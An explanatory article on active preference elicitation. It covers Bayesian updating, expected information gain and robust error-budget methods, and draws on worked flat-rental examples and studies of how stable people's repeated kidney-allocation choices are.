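# Eliciting preferences with active queries when real people answer

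## How a system learns preferences by choosing its questions

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, usually so that a computer can recommend or decide something for them. Few people could say how much rent a shorter commute is worth to them, but most can look at two flats and pick one. An elicitation system therefore collects simple choices and infers the preferences that probably produced them. An active system also uses the answers so far to choose its next question, called an active preference query, so that it learns as much as possible before the person tires of answering.

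*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to recommending news articles, and *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) applies it to recommending investment portfolios. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) applies it to public policy. People compare possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts, which has to trade deaths on the waiting list against survival after the operation, equity and travel. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm offers two ways of carrying an object through a cluttered space, and the person picks one. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two users who both ask an AI assistant how to treat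 lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and the other is a patient who wants plain advice, but neither will mention this unless the assistant asks.

### The query loop

Take a letting website and a renter who has never used it before. The site runs through these steps:

1. It describes every flat by the same few features, such as how cheap the flat is and how close to the centre.
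2. It starts with a belief about the renter's preference weights, the unknown numbers that say how much the renter cares about each feature. The belief is a probability for every candidate set of weights.
3. It picks two flats and asks which one the renter prefers. This is the query.
4. The renter answers.
5. The site updates its belief. Weights that made the answer likely gain probability and the others lose it.
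6. The site either goes back to pick another pair or stops and recommends the flat with the best expected score.

According to *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), most work on the subject has the same three parts: a representation of uncertainty about the person, a rule for making recommendations under that uncertainty, and queries that reduce it. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) mentions several reasons the questions can end: one option is proven best, the possible loss from a recommendation is too small to matter, a limit on time or mental effort is reached, or the person gets tired. The system should be able to recommend something even if the questions end early.

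### The formulas behind one round

The usual way to score an option is a weighted sum of its features, known as linear utility:

U(x) = w₁ × φ₁(x) + w₂ × φ₂(x) + …

Here φ₁(x) is the value of the first feature of option x, w₁ is the person's weight on that feature, and so on. Escamocher and colleagues illustrate the model with houses to rent, and the smaller example here uses two features. Flat A scores 3 for cheapness and 1 for closeness to the centre, while flat B scores 1 and 3. Suppose the site has only two hypotheses about the renter, each with probability 0.5. A thrifty renter puts a weight of 0.85 on cheapness and 0.15 on closeness, and a central renter has the reverse weights. For the thrifty renter, flat A is worth 3 × 0.85 + 1 × 0.15 = 2.7 and flat B is worth 1.3. For the central renter, flat A is worth 1.3 and flat B is worth 2.7.

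A weighted sum is a strong simplification, but a system that assumes much less about utility may need to ask more questions than anyone could answer. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if we assume only that more of a good thing never makes an option worse, finding the best compromise between just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of features.

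People do not always pick the option that scores higher, so the system also needs a choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each answer. The standard one is the softmax, which for two options also goes by the name Bradley–Terry:

P(person picks A) = exp(β × U(A)) / [exp(β × U(A)) + exp(β × U(B))]

Each option's share of the probability grows exponentially with its score. With two options, only the gap between their scores matters. A gap of zero makes the choice a coin toss, and a wider gap makes the higher-scoring option more likely to be chosen. β measures how reliably the person follows their own scores. At β = 1, the gap of 1.4 between the flats means that either kind of renter gives the answer that fits their own weights 80% of the time. At β = 0 every answer would be a coin toss, and at β = 2 the figure would be 94%. Standard methods use a single fixed β for all the feedback,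 as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains.

Bayes' rule turns an answer into a new belief:

new belief in w = P(answer, if the weights are w) × old belief in w, rescaled so that all beliefs add up to 1

Suppose the renter picks flat A. For the thrifty hypothesis the product is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and for the central one it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. After rescaling, the belief that the renter is thrifty stands at 0.8. The site then offers another pair with the same trade-off, and this time the renter goes for the flat near the centre. The products are now 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.2, which are equal, and the belief is back at 0.5. The renter has answered two questions and the site knows exactly as much as it did at the start. Had the second answer agreed with the first, the belief would have risen to 0.94. (Set-based methods delete every set of weights that an answer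 contradicts, so the first answer alone would have settled the matter, rightly or wrongly.)

The last formula puts a value on a query before anyone has answered it. It needs a measure of uncertainty, and the usual choice is Shannon's entropy H, which comes in bits. To compute it, multiply each probability by its own base-2 logarithm, add up the results and change the sign. A belief split 50/50 has an entropy of 1 bit, a belief of 0.8 against 0.2 has 0.72 bits, and certainty has none. Expected information gain is then

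EIG(query) = H(belief now) − average of H(belief after the answer)

where the average runs over the possible answers, each counted in proportion to its probability. For the first pair of flats both answers would leave the site at 0.8 against 0.2, one way or the other, so the query is worth 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

With the belief at 0.8, a second query of the same kind is worth less. There is a 68% chance that the renter confirms the first answer, which leaves 0.32 bits of uncertainty, and a 32% chance that the renter contradicts it, which leaves a full bit. The average is 0.54 bits, so the expected gain is only 0.18 bits. Because this gain is an average, a query can be worth asking and still increase the site's uncertainty, as the contradictory answer did.

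### Choosing a question or drawing one at random

Instead of selecting pairs actively, a system can draw them at random or fix them in advance. A system that asks random questions still learns, because it updates its belief in the same way after every answer, but it doesn't use that belief to pick the next pair. Bose and colleagues include random selection among their strategies to separate the effect of the choice of questions from the effect of the belief model.

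Much of a random questionnaire is wasted. Suppose the site draws flat C, which scores 3 on both features, and flat D, which scores 1 on both. Either kind of renter picks C with a probability of 0.88, so the belief stays at 0.5 whatever the answer, and the gain is zero. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019) gives two reasons not to ask about every pair, even when that is feasible. Earlier answers have already made some queries obvious, and noise makes others too ambiguous to be useful. Choosing queries by expected information gain avoids both kinds, because the gain is high where the "model is uncertain, but human can give a clear answer", as the lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* put it. Volume removal, an older rule, picks the query that is expected to rule out the largest share of candidate weights.

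Bose and colleagues also distinguish information gain from a simpler active rule, uncertainty sampling, in which the system asks about whichever single preference is least certain. Information gain also counts what an answer would reveal about the other preferences. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so a question about one provides some evidence about the other.

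Even well-chosen questions cannot reduce the number of answers needed below a certain minimum, because one choice between two options carries at most one bit, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Singling out one of 1,000 equally likely kinds of renter therefore takes at least 10 answers, even from someone who never errs. If each answer carries 0.28 bits, it takes about 36. Active selection tries to stay close to the minimum. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) gives an active method that, with error-free answers, needs on the order of m × log(√m/ε) queries, where m is the number of features and ε is the acceptable error in the estimate. Because of the logarithm, halving the acceptable error adds a roughly constant number of questions per feature rather than doubling the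 total.

In practice the system plans only one question ahead. Finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general, so Bıyık and colleagues choose the best query for the next update and then repeat the process. They also subtract a penalty from each query's expected gain, and the session ends when no query's gain exceeds its penalty. If every question to the renter carried a penalty of 0.2 bits and no better pair were available, the site would ask the first question, with an expected gain of 0.28 bits, and then stop, because a second would add only 0.18.

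### Assumptions about the person who answers

Developers usually test a query method on simulated users before they recruit people. The simplest simulated user is a program that holds a set of "true" weights and uses them to answer every query. Bıyık and colleagues' simulated users answer according to the same softmax formula that the learning algorithm uses to interpret the answers. In *PREF-XAI* (2026), the simulated user's true utility has the same mathematical form as the model that the system fits. Such users satisfy the loop's assumptions unless the developer deliberately adds flaws. Real people may not satisfy them, and where problems arise depends on which assumption fails.

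The update step assumes that the weights are stable, so it treats the first answer and the tenth as evidence about the same set of numbers. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) state this assumption openly in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, and Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on decisions under uncertain preferences, warns that tastes drift in practice. The renter who picked the cheap flat and then the central one may not have made a mistake. Perhaps the first question made them think about the commute, and they changed their mind. From the second answer alone, the site would put the probability that the renter is thrifty at 0.2, but it still counts the first answer and arrives at 0.5. In an active system, an outdated answer can also lead to worse questions, since each answer helps select the ones that follow.

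The choice model can be wrong in several ways. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, single out two common assumptions about utility: that it is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, and that the system can see all the information the person uses. A renter who minds distance only when there is no parking violates the first. If the site's list of features omits parking, the same renter also violates the second, and this problem exists before the site asks any questions. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, add that models of choice commonly assume that a person always has a preference and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A all at once. The assumed error rate can also be wrong. If the renter is right only 60% of the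 time, one answer justifies a belief of 0.6, so the site's 0.8 is overconfident.

Merker and colleagues observe that the standard choice model does not explicitly account for attention when a person answers. It treats the person as responding to the total score, as if they had taken in every feature. If a central renter in a hurry reads only the rents, they pick flat A, and the site's probability that they are thrifty rises to 0.8. After three such answers, the probability of this wrong hypothesis is 98%. Random slips tend to cancel out over a long session, but this habit biases the answers in the same direction every time.

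The formulas also leave out wording. They compute the probability of an answer from only the features and the weights, but the renter sees a photograph or a sentence rather than a list of feature scores. In Handa and colleagues' system, for example, a language model turns the chosen pair of feature lists into an ordinary question. "Cheap and remote" and "affordable and quiet" could describe the same flat, and a simulated user that computes its answer from the scores would treat them alike. The formulas leave out the order of the questions too, because Bıyık and colleagues, like most others, assume that each answer depends only on the current query and the weights. If a renter recognises a repeated question and gives the same answer to be consistent, the second answer adds no evidence, but the system's belief still rises from 0.8 to 0.94.

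Finally, the loop does not account for users' limited patience unless a designer builds that in. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) treats every question as a burden because users do not like to answer them. Waiting adds to that burden, and Foschini and colleagues note that users wait longer when a system takes longer to compute its next query. A program simulating a user is not bothered by questions or waiting, and *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes language models in the role of users as tireless. A real renter may close the page after the first answer. The site then has to make a recommendation based on a belief of 0.8, and even if every other assumption holds, it will misclassify one renter in five.

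## How often people contradict their own answers

When the renter picked the cheap flat and then the central one, the letting site could detect the contradiction but not its cause, and different causes require different responses.

### Why two answers may conflict

The simplest cause is a slip, when the renter means to click on one flat and hits the other. The renter may also be nearly indifferent. If two flats are worth about the same to them, either answer is honest, and they may well give the other one tomorrow.

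The weight people give to each factor can also form or shift while they answer. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about which of two patients should receive a donor kidney. Four changed their opinions during the discussion. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their decision.

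Choices can also be circular. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) gives an example from a poll about dividing a budget among three purposes. The respondent preferred a 25/50/25 split to 42/32/26, and 42/32/26 to 25/32/43, but then preferred 25/32/43 to 25/50/25. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because each budget would have to score higher than itself. Circular choices seem to be uncommon, at least among similar options, since 69 of 76 participants made none within any group of comparisons. But only 26 of the 76 kept the same order of preference when the study transformed the budgets to different degrees.

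Finally, a person may follow a consistent rule that the system's model cannot represent. Ten of the 20 interviewees in the kidney study used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Suppose such a person chooses a patient with one dependent over a patient with none who has waited two years longer. They then choose a patient with one dependent over a patient with three, because the first has waited a year longer. In a weighted sum, the first answer means one dependent outweighs two years of waiting, and the second means one year outweighs two dependents. No positive weights fit both answers, so the system would attribute the conflict to error.

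Asking the same question again can expose a slip, a near-tie or a change of mind, but someone who has circular preferences or follows an unusual rule may give the same answers every time. When the answers do change, the causes are hard to separate, as *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) argues for choices involving risk. Any test of whether preferences are stable also relies on assumptions about noise and how people differ, so a failed test may mean only that those assumptions are wrong.

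### The same kidney patients, up to 20 times

According to *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026), much of the research on elicitation assumes that a person always makes the same choice in the same situation. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by repeatedly asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks.

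Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two, so a participant could face the same choice 10 or 20 times. To make repeats harder to recognise, the researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of their features. They designed three of the six pairs to be uncontroversial and three to divide opinion. They discarded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check, and analysed only participants who had answered at least 300 questions. That left 19 participants in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

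Their main measure is response stability, the share of times a person gives their more frequent answer to a repeated question. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable. The lowest possible value is 50%, but a person who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59%, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

In Study Two, average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% for the uncontroversial pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% for the controversial ones. If a person is 86% stable and answers independently each time, they will contradict themselves about 24% of the time when asked the same question twice. Individual stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs. In Study One, only one of the three pairs meant to be controversial really divided the participants, and its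 stability was 89.7%.

Mistakes that people notice can explain little of this inconsistency. After each choice in Study Two, a window showed which patient was about to receive the kidney and let participants go back. They did so in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the controversial pairs.

Haste does not seem to explain these contradictions either. Average stability was 93.1% over all repeated pairs and 92.1% when Boerstler and colleagues counted only answers that took at least nine seconds. On the controversial pairs, people were slower when they departed from their usual answer. For one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones. A slow answer may therefore indicate a hard choice, which is why some algorithms in the next section use response times.

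Stability depended less on how many features differed between the patients than on how closely those differences offset each other. In one uncontroversial pair, patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B only 5, and A also had more dependents, a longer wait and a healthier weight. Only the hours each could work after the operation favoured B. In one controversial pair, A would gain 25 years and B 20, while B had waited two years longer and could work 20 more hours a week. The patients differed on all five features in both pairs, but stability was 99.0% for the uncontroversial pair and 85.8% for the controversial one.

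The researchers estimated each person's weights from their answers and measured a choice's difficulty by the gap between the two patients' scores, rather than by asking participants how hard it felt. A small gap counted as a difficult choice. On the controversial pairs, answers were more stable when the gap was larger (a correlation of 0.43). The softmax predicts this pattern, which is also consistent with people being nearly indifferent when the gap is small. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who is indifferent between two patients can alternate between them without changing their underlying strategy.

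They also looked for changes in the strategy itself. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then counted how often two models for the same person predicted the same choice across all 5.76 million possible pairs in Study Two. On average, the models agreed on 79.6% of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly, so the researchers repeated the analysis on simulated answers from a fixed rule that never errs. Agreement between those sessions was 88.6%. They take the nine-point difference as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But a person with fixed weights who wavers on close calls would also show less agreement than a rule that never errs, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

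Models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, so participants seem to have agreed with themselves only slightly more than with other people. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because the models of different people each used all of a person's sessions and so had less estimation error than a model of a single session.

### Larger samples and other kinds of choice

The two kidney studies were small, and their participants were all lay people with nothing at stake. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight features per patient and up to five sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the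 other.

The researchers again found that people's answers were less stable on pairs with a small score gap. This time they estimated the weights only from pairs that were not repeated, so someone changing their answer on a repeated pair could not itself shrink that pair's gap. Answers were also less stable among people who used more features, and modestly less stable among people who took longer.

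They then split the participants at the median on two measures: the stability of their answers and the stability of the models fitted to their sessions. The largest groups were the 147 people above the median on both and the 153 below it on both. The stable group increasingly relied on the feature that mattered most to them. The unstable group used many features and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. A neural network trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one.

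People's decisions may become simpler over time because they are tired and have stopped reading most of the features, in which case a system should give more weight to their earlier answers. But if they have worked out what they care about, their later answers are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot reliably distinguish these cases using choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

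Repeated choices can be far more stable when the options are familiar. In an experiment from *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), people answered two questions about snacks ten times each, and most gave the same answer to each question every time. Nine of these people consistently ranked fruit snacks above 3 Musketeers bars and the bars above M&M's, while six had the opposite order. Memory may explain some of this consistency, since a question about three well-known snacks is easier to recognise than a table of patient features.

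The snack results also show that disagreement between people doesn't measure how inconsistent each person is. Pooling the answers of these two groups would make people look undecided. The kidney data show the same pattern. Across all participants in Boerstler and colleagues' Study Two, answers to one controversial pair split 53% to 47%, yet individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time.

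### Why active selection meets more contradictions

Randomly drawn pairs include many easy choices, and people rarely contradict themselves on these. Active selection skips most of them. As the system learns, the pairs it is still uncertain about tend to become close calls for the person too.

The two flats from the previous section illustrate the change. For a renter who puts a weight of w on cheapness and 1 − w on closeness to the centre, flat A scores 4w − 2 more than flat B. At the start, when the site considers only w = 0.85 and w = 0.15, the scores differ by 1.4 for either kind of renter. If earlier answers have narrowed w down to 0.5 or 0.6, the difference is only 0 or 0.4, and the renter picks flat A 50% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. An answer then provides less than 0.01 bits of information about w, compared with 0.28 bits for the original query.

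The softmax already allows for more errors on close calls, as long as β is right. A method that assumes one error rate for all queries does not. Take rough figures from the kidney studies: a 1% chance of an unusual answer on an easy pair and 14% on a hard one. If a quarter of the pairs in a random questionnaire are hard, 20 questions will produce about one unusual answer. If active selection makes all 20 pairs hard, there will be almost three. Avoiding hard pairs altogether is not a solution, because Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to difficult pairs say the most about where a person switches from one option to the other. (A later section covers attempts to find questions that are informative but still easy to answer.)

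Active systems are also vulnerable to misleading answers because each answer helps determine the next questions. After a misleading answer, the system may ask several questions that refine its estimate in the wrong region.

### Simulations of unstable and noisy users

Keswani and colleagues tested these worries on simulated users in their 2024 active learning paper, discussed in the previous section. In the basic set-up, each user had a random set of weights and answered up to 50 questions. The researchers checked how many of 1,000 new choices the learned weights predicted correctly, averaged over 50 users. They compared random questions with two active methods. The first, called the boundary method here, selects the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate. The second is Bayesian and selects the question with the highest expected information gain.

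To imitate unstable preferences, the researchers changed a user's weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some users dropped every feature except their most important one, some went from one feature to many, and some switched to entirely new weights. Before the change, both active methods were always more accurate than random questions. Afterwards, the results depended mostly on the number of features and when the change happened. The researchers also varied the noise and gave some users decision rules that the learning model could not represent.

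| Simulated user | Active selection compared with random |
|---|---|
| Five features, weights change early | The Bayesian method fell behind but regained its lead, within about 10 questions for users who kept only their top feature |
| Ten features, weights change after 20 or 30 questions | In many cases both active methods were no better or were worse for the rest of the session |
| Fixed weights, more errors on close calls | The Bayesian method stayed ahead even with heavy noise, while the boundary method lost its lead |
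| Weights vary randomly from question to question | No clear advantage at almost any level of noise |
| If-then rules instead of a weighted sum | With few features, both were similar or worse; with many, the Bayesian method was slightly better after 30 questions |
| Features that interact, or that the system cannot see | Better when there were few of them, but the lead shrank as their number grew |

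Ordinary noise, which mostly affects close calls and doesn't change the weights, is therefore no reason to give up active selection. Changes in the weights are a more serious problem. After a late change, active selection did worse than random selection because its earlier questions suited the old weights and it kept using the old answers to choose new questions.

It is unclear how often real people resemble the difficult cases. The stable participants in the 2025 kidney study moved towards their most important feature. This is a mild form of a change that the Bayesian method recovered from well when it came early. The 153 participants who were unstable on both measures look more like the simulated users whose weights vary or switch, and active selection had little or no advantage for those users. But these participants answered 60 questions per session over several days, and their weights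 may move much less during ten questions on a letting site. The simulations also cannot show how a real person would react to the questions an active method selects.

### Bias from questions that depend on earlier answers

Adaptive questions can distort estimates even if a person's weights never change and their errors cancel out on average. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found this in conjoint analysis, a widely used market research method that estimates how much people value each feature of a product from their judgments of hypothetical products. In the version they examined, people rate how much they prefer one product to another, and the software keeps choosing pairs that look nearly equal in value.

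Hauser and Toubia prove the result for products with two features, and a numerical example shows how it arises. Suppose a laptop bag's handle is worth 30 points to someone and its logo 20. The software first asks them to compare a bag that has only the handle with a bag that has only the logo. The true difference is 10 points, but the person's rating is equally likely to be 15 points too high or 15 points too low.

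- If the error is upwards, they rate the handle 25 points higher. The logo now looks like the less valuable feature, so the closest remaining comparison is a bag with a logo against one without. They correctly say 20. The software concludes that the logo is worth 20 and the handle 45.
- If the error is downwards, they rate the logo 5 points higher. The software asks about the handle instead, and they correctly say 30. It concludes that the handle is worth 30 and the logo 35.

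The average estimate is 37.5 for the handle and 27.5 for the logo. Both are 7.5 points too high, which is a larger error relative to the logo's true value than to the handle's. If the software had asked about the logo in both cases, the estimates for the handle would have been 45 and 15, which average to the correct value of 30. The bias arises because the error in the first answer determines the second question.

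Hauser and Toubia liken this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize. Similarly, the pair that looks most equal is probably less equal than it looks. In simulations the bias was roughly 12% to 18%. It disappeared when they kept the selected questions but drew new errors for the answers, which confirms that the bias came from the link between errors and later questions.

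They also had data from real people who evaluated laptop bags. The estimated feature values were 42% larger on average among the 80 people who received adaptive questions than among the 88 who received a fixed set. Because the two groups were made up of different people, the winner's curse may not explain the whole gap. Response error was 16% larger for the adaptive questions, so there was no sign that nearly equal pairs made people answer more carefully.

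These results concern ratings. Hauser and Toubia tested an algorithm that adapts A-or-B questions and found no significant difference in bias between its questions and fixed ones.

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that the problem can be ignored once the data are in, provided the analysis uses the full likelihood, meaning the probability of everything recorded for each possible set of weights. For a session of two questions it looks like this:

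P(session, if the weights are w) = P(question 1) × P(answer 1, if w) × P(question 2, given question 1 and answer 1) × P(answer 2, if w)

The software chooses question 2 based on what it has recorded, not on the person's true weights. The probability of asking each question is therefore the same for every candidate w, so it cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the beliefs. This leaves the product of the answer probabilities, as if someone had fixed the questions in advance. The query loop in the previous section already updates this way.

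The reply does not refute the laptop bag arithmetic, because it addresses a different question. Hauser and Toubia ask what happens on average if the same person goes through many sessions. Liu and colleagues ask what to believe after seeing one session. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, explain that the estimates may still be biased in a short session but are consistent, meaning they approach the true values as data accumulate.

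Danaf and colleagues extend the argument from ratings to choices, under two conditions. The starting questions must not depend on the person's preferences through information that the analysis leaves out, and the analysis must include all the answers. A rental site would violate the first condition if it chose the opening pair from the renter's browsing history and then ignored that history when estimating the weights. In Danaf and colleagues' simulations of a recommender system, the resulting bias shrank as each person made more choices. Hauser and Toubia's figure for response error comes from an analysis that violates the second condition, because it used only the paired comparisons and left out the earlier feature ratings that had helped to select them.

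This is a problem for systems that expect preferences to settle during a session. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring a certain number of early answers as one remedy. But those answers helped choose the later questions, so dropping them can bring the bias back unless they are unrelated to the person's current weights. Keeping them is safe only if the choice model describes how the weights may have changed since then, which a model with a single fixed set of weights cannot do.

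## Learning from answers that may be wrong

If early answers have to stay in the analysis, the update step must allow for errors in them. The set-based methods from the first section don't, because they never restore a set of weights that an answer has ruled out.

### How one slip can exclude the true weights

Suppose a renter puts a weight of w = 0.46 on cheapness and 0.54 on closeness to the centre. Flat A's score minus flat B's is 4w − 2 = −0.16, so the renter slightly prefers B but clicks A by mistake. The site then rules out every w below 0.5, including the true value. Later answers, all correct, lower the upper limit, and the estimate settles just above 0.5.

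Active selection makes the mistake hard to discover. To expose it, the site would have to ask, for example, a question whose answer depends on whether w is above or below 0.48. But every weight the site still considers possible predicts the same answer to that question, so the site calculates that asking it would provide no information and selects a different one.

If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the true weights are still among the candidates after ten answers only 60% of the time. In *Robust Best Point Selection under Unreliable User Feedback*, Chen and Wong (2024) report that methods assuming every answer is correct found the user's best option less than 70% of the time in a test with a million options and four features.

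### An error budget

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, also keep a set of possible weights, but they soften each cut. The chosen option no longer has to score higher than the other one. It may score lower by up to an allowance ε:

U(chosen) − U(other) ≥ −ε

Each answer gets an allowance for error, and the allowances can total at most a budget, Γ. A set of weights remains possible if some division of the budget makes it consistent with every answer so far.

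To set the budget, Vayanos and colleagues suppose that a random shock disturbs the score of each option when the person judges it. The shocks follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. After k answers the budget is

Γ(k) = 2σ√k × erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

where p is the desired probability that the budget is large enough, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function, which converts a probability into a distance on the normal curve. For σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, erf⁻¹(0.8) is 0.906, so the budget is 0.18 after one answer and 0.57 after ten. It grows with the square root of k because independent shocks partly cancel. The average allowance per answer therefore shrinks, from 0.18 to less than 0.06. (From the second answer on, p is only a rough guide. The formula lets shocks in opposite directions offset each other, whereas allowances are never negative and simply add up.)

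With this budget, the renter's mistaken answer no longer rules out the true weight of 0.46. Choosing A now implies only that 4w − 2 is at least −0.18, so w is at least 0.455. Suppose the site then offers another pair with the same trade-off and the renter picks the flat near the centre. The budget for two answers is 0.26, and the answers are consistent only if w lies between 0.44 and 0.56. The contradictory answers are therefore evidence that the renter is close to indifferent. The site recalculates the whole set with the larger budget, so some weights just below 0.455 become possible again.

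A drawback of the budget is that it protects people who waver over close calls much better than people who misclick on easy questions. For the central renter from the first section, whose w is 0.15, flat B is better by 1.4. If they choose A by mistake, the budget takes 60 answers to reach 1.4, even if the other answers use none of it. Vayanos and colleagues count this strictness as an advantage over an earlier method by Bertsimas and O'Hair, which limits the number of wrong answers but not their size and so has to allow for very unlikely errors.

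### Recommending for the worst case

A set of possible weights has no probabilities attached, so the system cannot rank options by expected score. Vayanos and colleagues use a max-min rule, which finds each option's lowest score across the remaining weights and recommends the option whose lowest score is highest.

Suppose the site also lists flat E, which scores 1.95 on both features and so is worth 1.95 to everyone. The renter has picked A over B. With no error allowance, w is at least 0.5, so A is worth at least 2.0 and the site recommends it. With the allowance, the lower bound on A's value falls to 1.91, so the site recommends E. This caution can leave the renter worse off. If they are thrifty, with w = 0.85, their answer was correct and A is worth 2.7 to them, but they get a flat worth 1.95.

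The same reasoning selects the questions:

1. For each possible question, work out which weights would remain after each answer.
2. Find the best guaranteed score for each of those sets.
3. Keep the lower of these scores, as if the least helpful answer were certain to come.
4. Ask the question for which this score is highest.

Under this rule, asking the renter to choose between A and B doesn't help here, because E remains the safest recommendation after either answer. Vayanos and colleagues prove more generally that if the system can recommend any blend of its options, no set of questions improves the guarantee under the max-min rule. For example, if the renter could split the year between A and B, half a year in each would be worth 2.0 whatever the weights are. At w = 0.5 every other split is also worth 2.0, so no recommendation can guarantee more while w = 0.5 remains possible, and in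 the worst case the answers never rule it out.

A less cautious alternative is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from whichever option would have been best for the person. After the renter picks A, flat A can fall short by at most 0.18, but E can fall short by 1.05, so this rule recommends A. In one set of simulations, questions chosen to limit regret brought the worst-case regret down to 0.53, compared with 0.58 for max-min questions. They also lowered the worst-case utility from 0.84 to 0.75. (Both measures run from 0 to 1.)

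Vayanos and colleagues compared their max-min method with random questions and four earlier methods on simulated users. They measured the worst-case guarantee each method reached after ten questions, on a scale from 0 (before any questions) to 1 (full knowledge of the user). The max-min method averaged 0.94, compared with 0.73 for the best rival, a Bayesian method, and 0.70 for random questions. But the max-min method optimises this guarantee directly. Ranked by the users' true preferences, its recommendation came 4.3rd on average and the Bayesian method's came 4.0th, so its large worst-case advantage did not carry over to the typical case.

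The regret version was also tested on choosing among 25 policies for allocating housing to homeless people, again with simulated users. After seven questions, it always found the user's best policy if the answers contained no errors. With errors, the policy it recommended never ranked below sixth. On average, a wrong guess at σ changed the worst-case rank by about half a place when the system adapted its questions, and by 2.4 places when it fixed them all in advance. The simulated users made the kind of errors that the budget assumes, but real people may not. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tried the max-min method on 193 people and report a 21% advantage over random questions in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. A later section describes the trial.

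### A consistency parameter

A Bayesian system can handle wrong answers without an error budget, since no answer reduces a belief to zero. How far one answer moves the belief depends on β, the consistency parameter in the softmax formula. If β is wrong, each answer moves the belief too far or not far enough.

Suppose a renter is either thrifty or central, and their true β is 1, so they answer pairs like A and B correctly 80% of the time. The site keeps offering such pairs until the probability it assigns to one hypothesis passes 90%.

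| β that the site assumes | Belief after one answer | Average number of answers | Wrong conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 6.6 | 0.4% |
| 1 (correct) | 80% | 2.9 | 6% |
| 2 | 94% | 1 | 20% |

If β is too high, the site stops after one answer and gets one renter in five wrong, although it calculates an error rate of one in seventeen. The site asks unnecessary questions if β is too low, which tries the renter's patience.

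Assuming the wrong β also distorts the choice of questions. At the correct β of 1, asking about A and B reveals almost nothing about whether w is 0.5 or 0.6, but a site that assumes β = 10 would expect 0.26 bits of information from the answer. It would therefore ask about options too close in value for real people to choose between reliably.

The site can treat β as another unknown and learn it for each person. Suppose it starts by considering β = 0.5 and β = 2 equally likely, and the renter gives two conflicting answers about the same trade-off. The answers cancel out as evidence about the weights, but they still help the site estimate how consistent the renter is. The probability of such a contradiction is 0.22 if β = 0.5 and 0.05 if β = 2, so the probability that β = 0.5 rises to 80%.

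This only works if the weights have a fixed scale, such as adding up to 1. Otherwise doubling β and halving every weight would give the same probabilities. Even with a fixed scale, a short session can mislead, because a consistent person who is nearly indifferent between the options contradicts themselves just as an inconsistent person does. An easy question can distinguish the two. Flat C is better than flat D on both features, so someone who picks D is probably careless, whatever their weights are. But for the same reason, the question reveals nothing about those weights.

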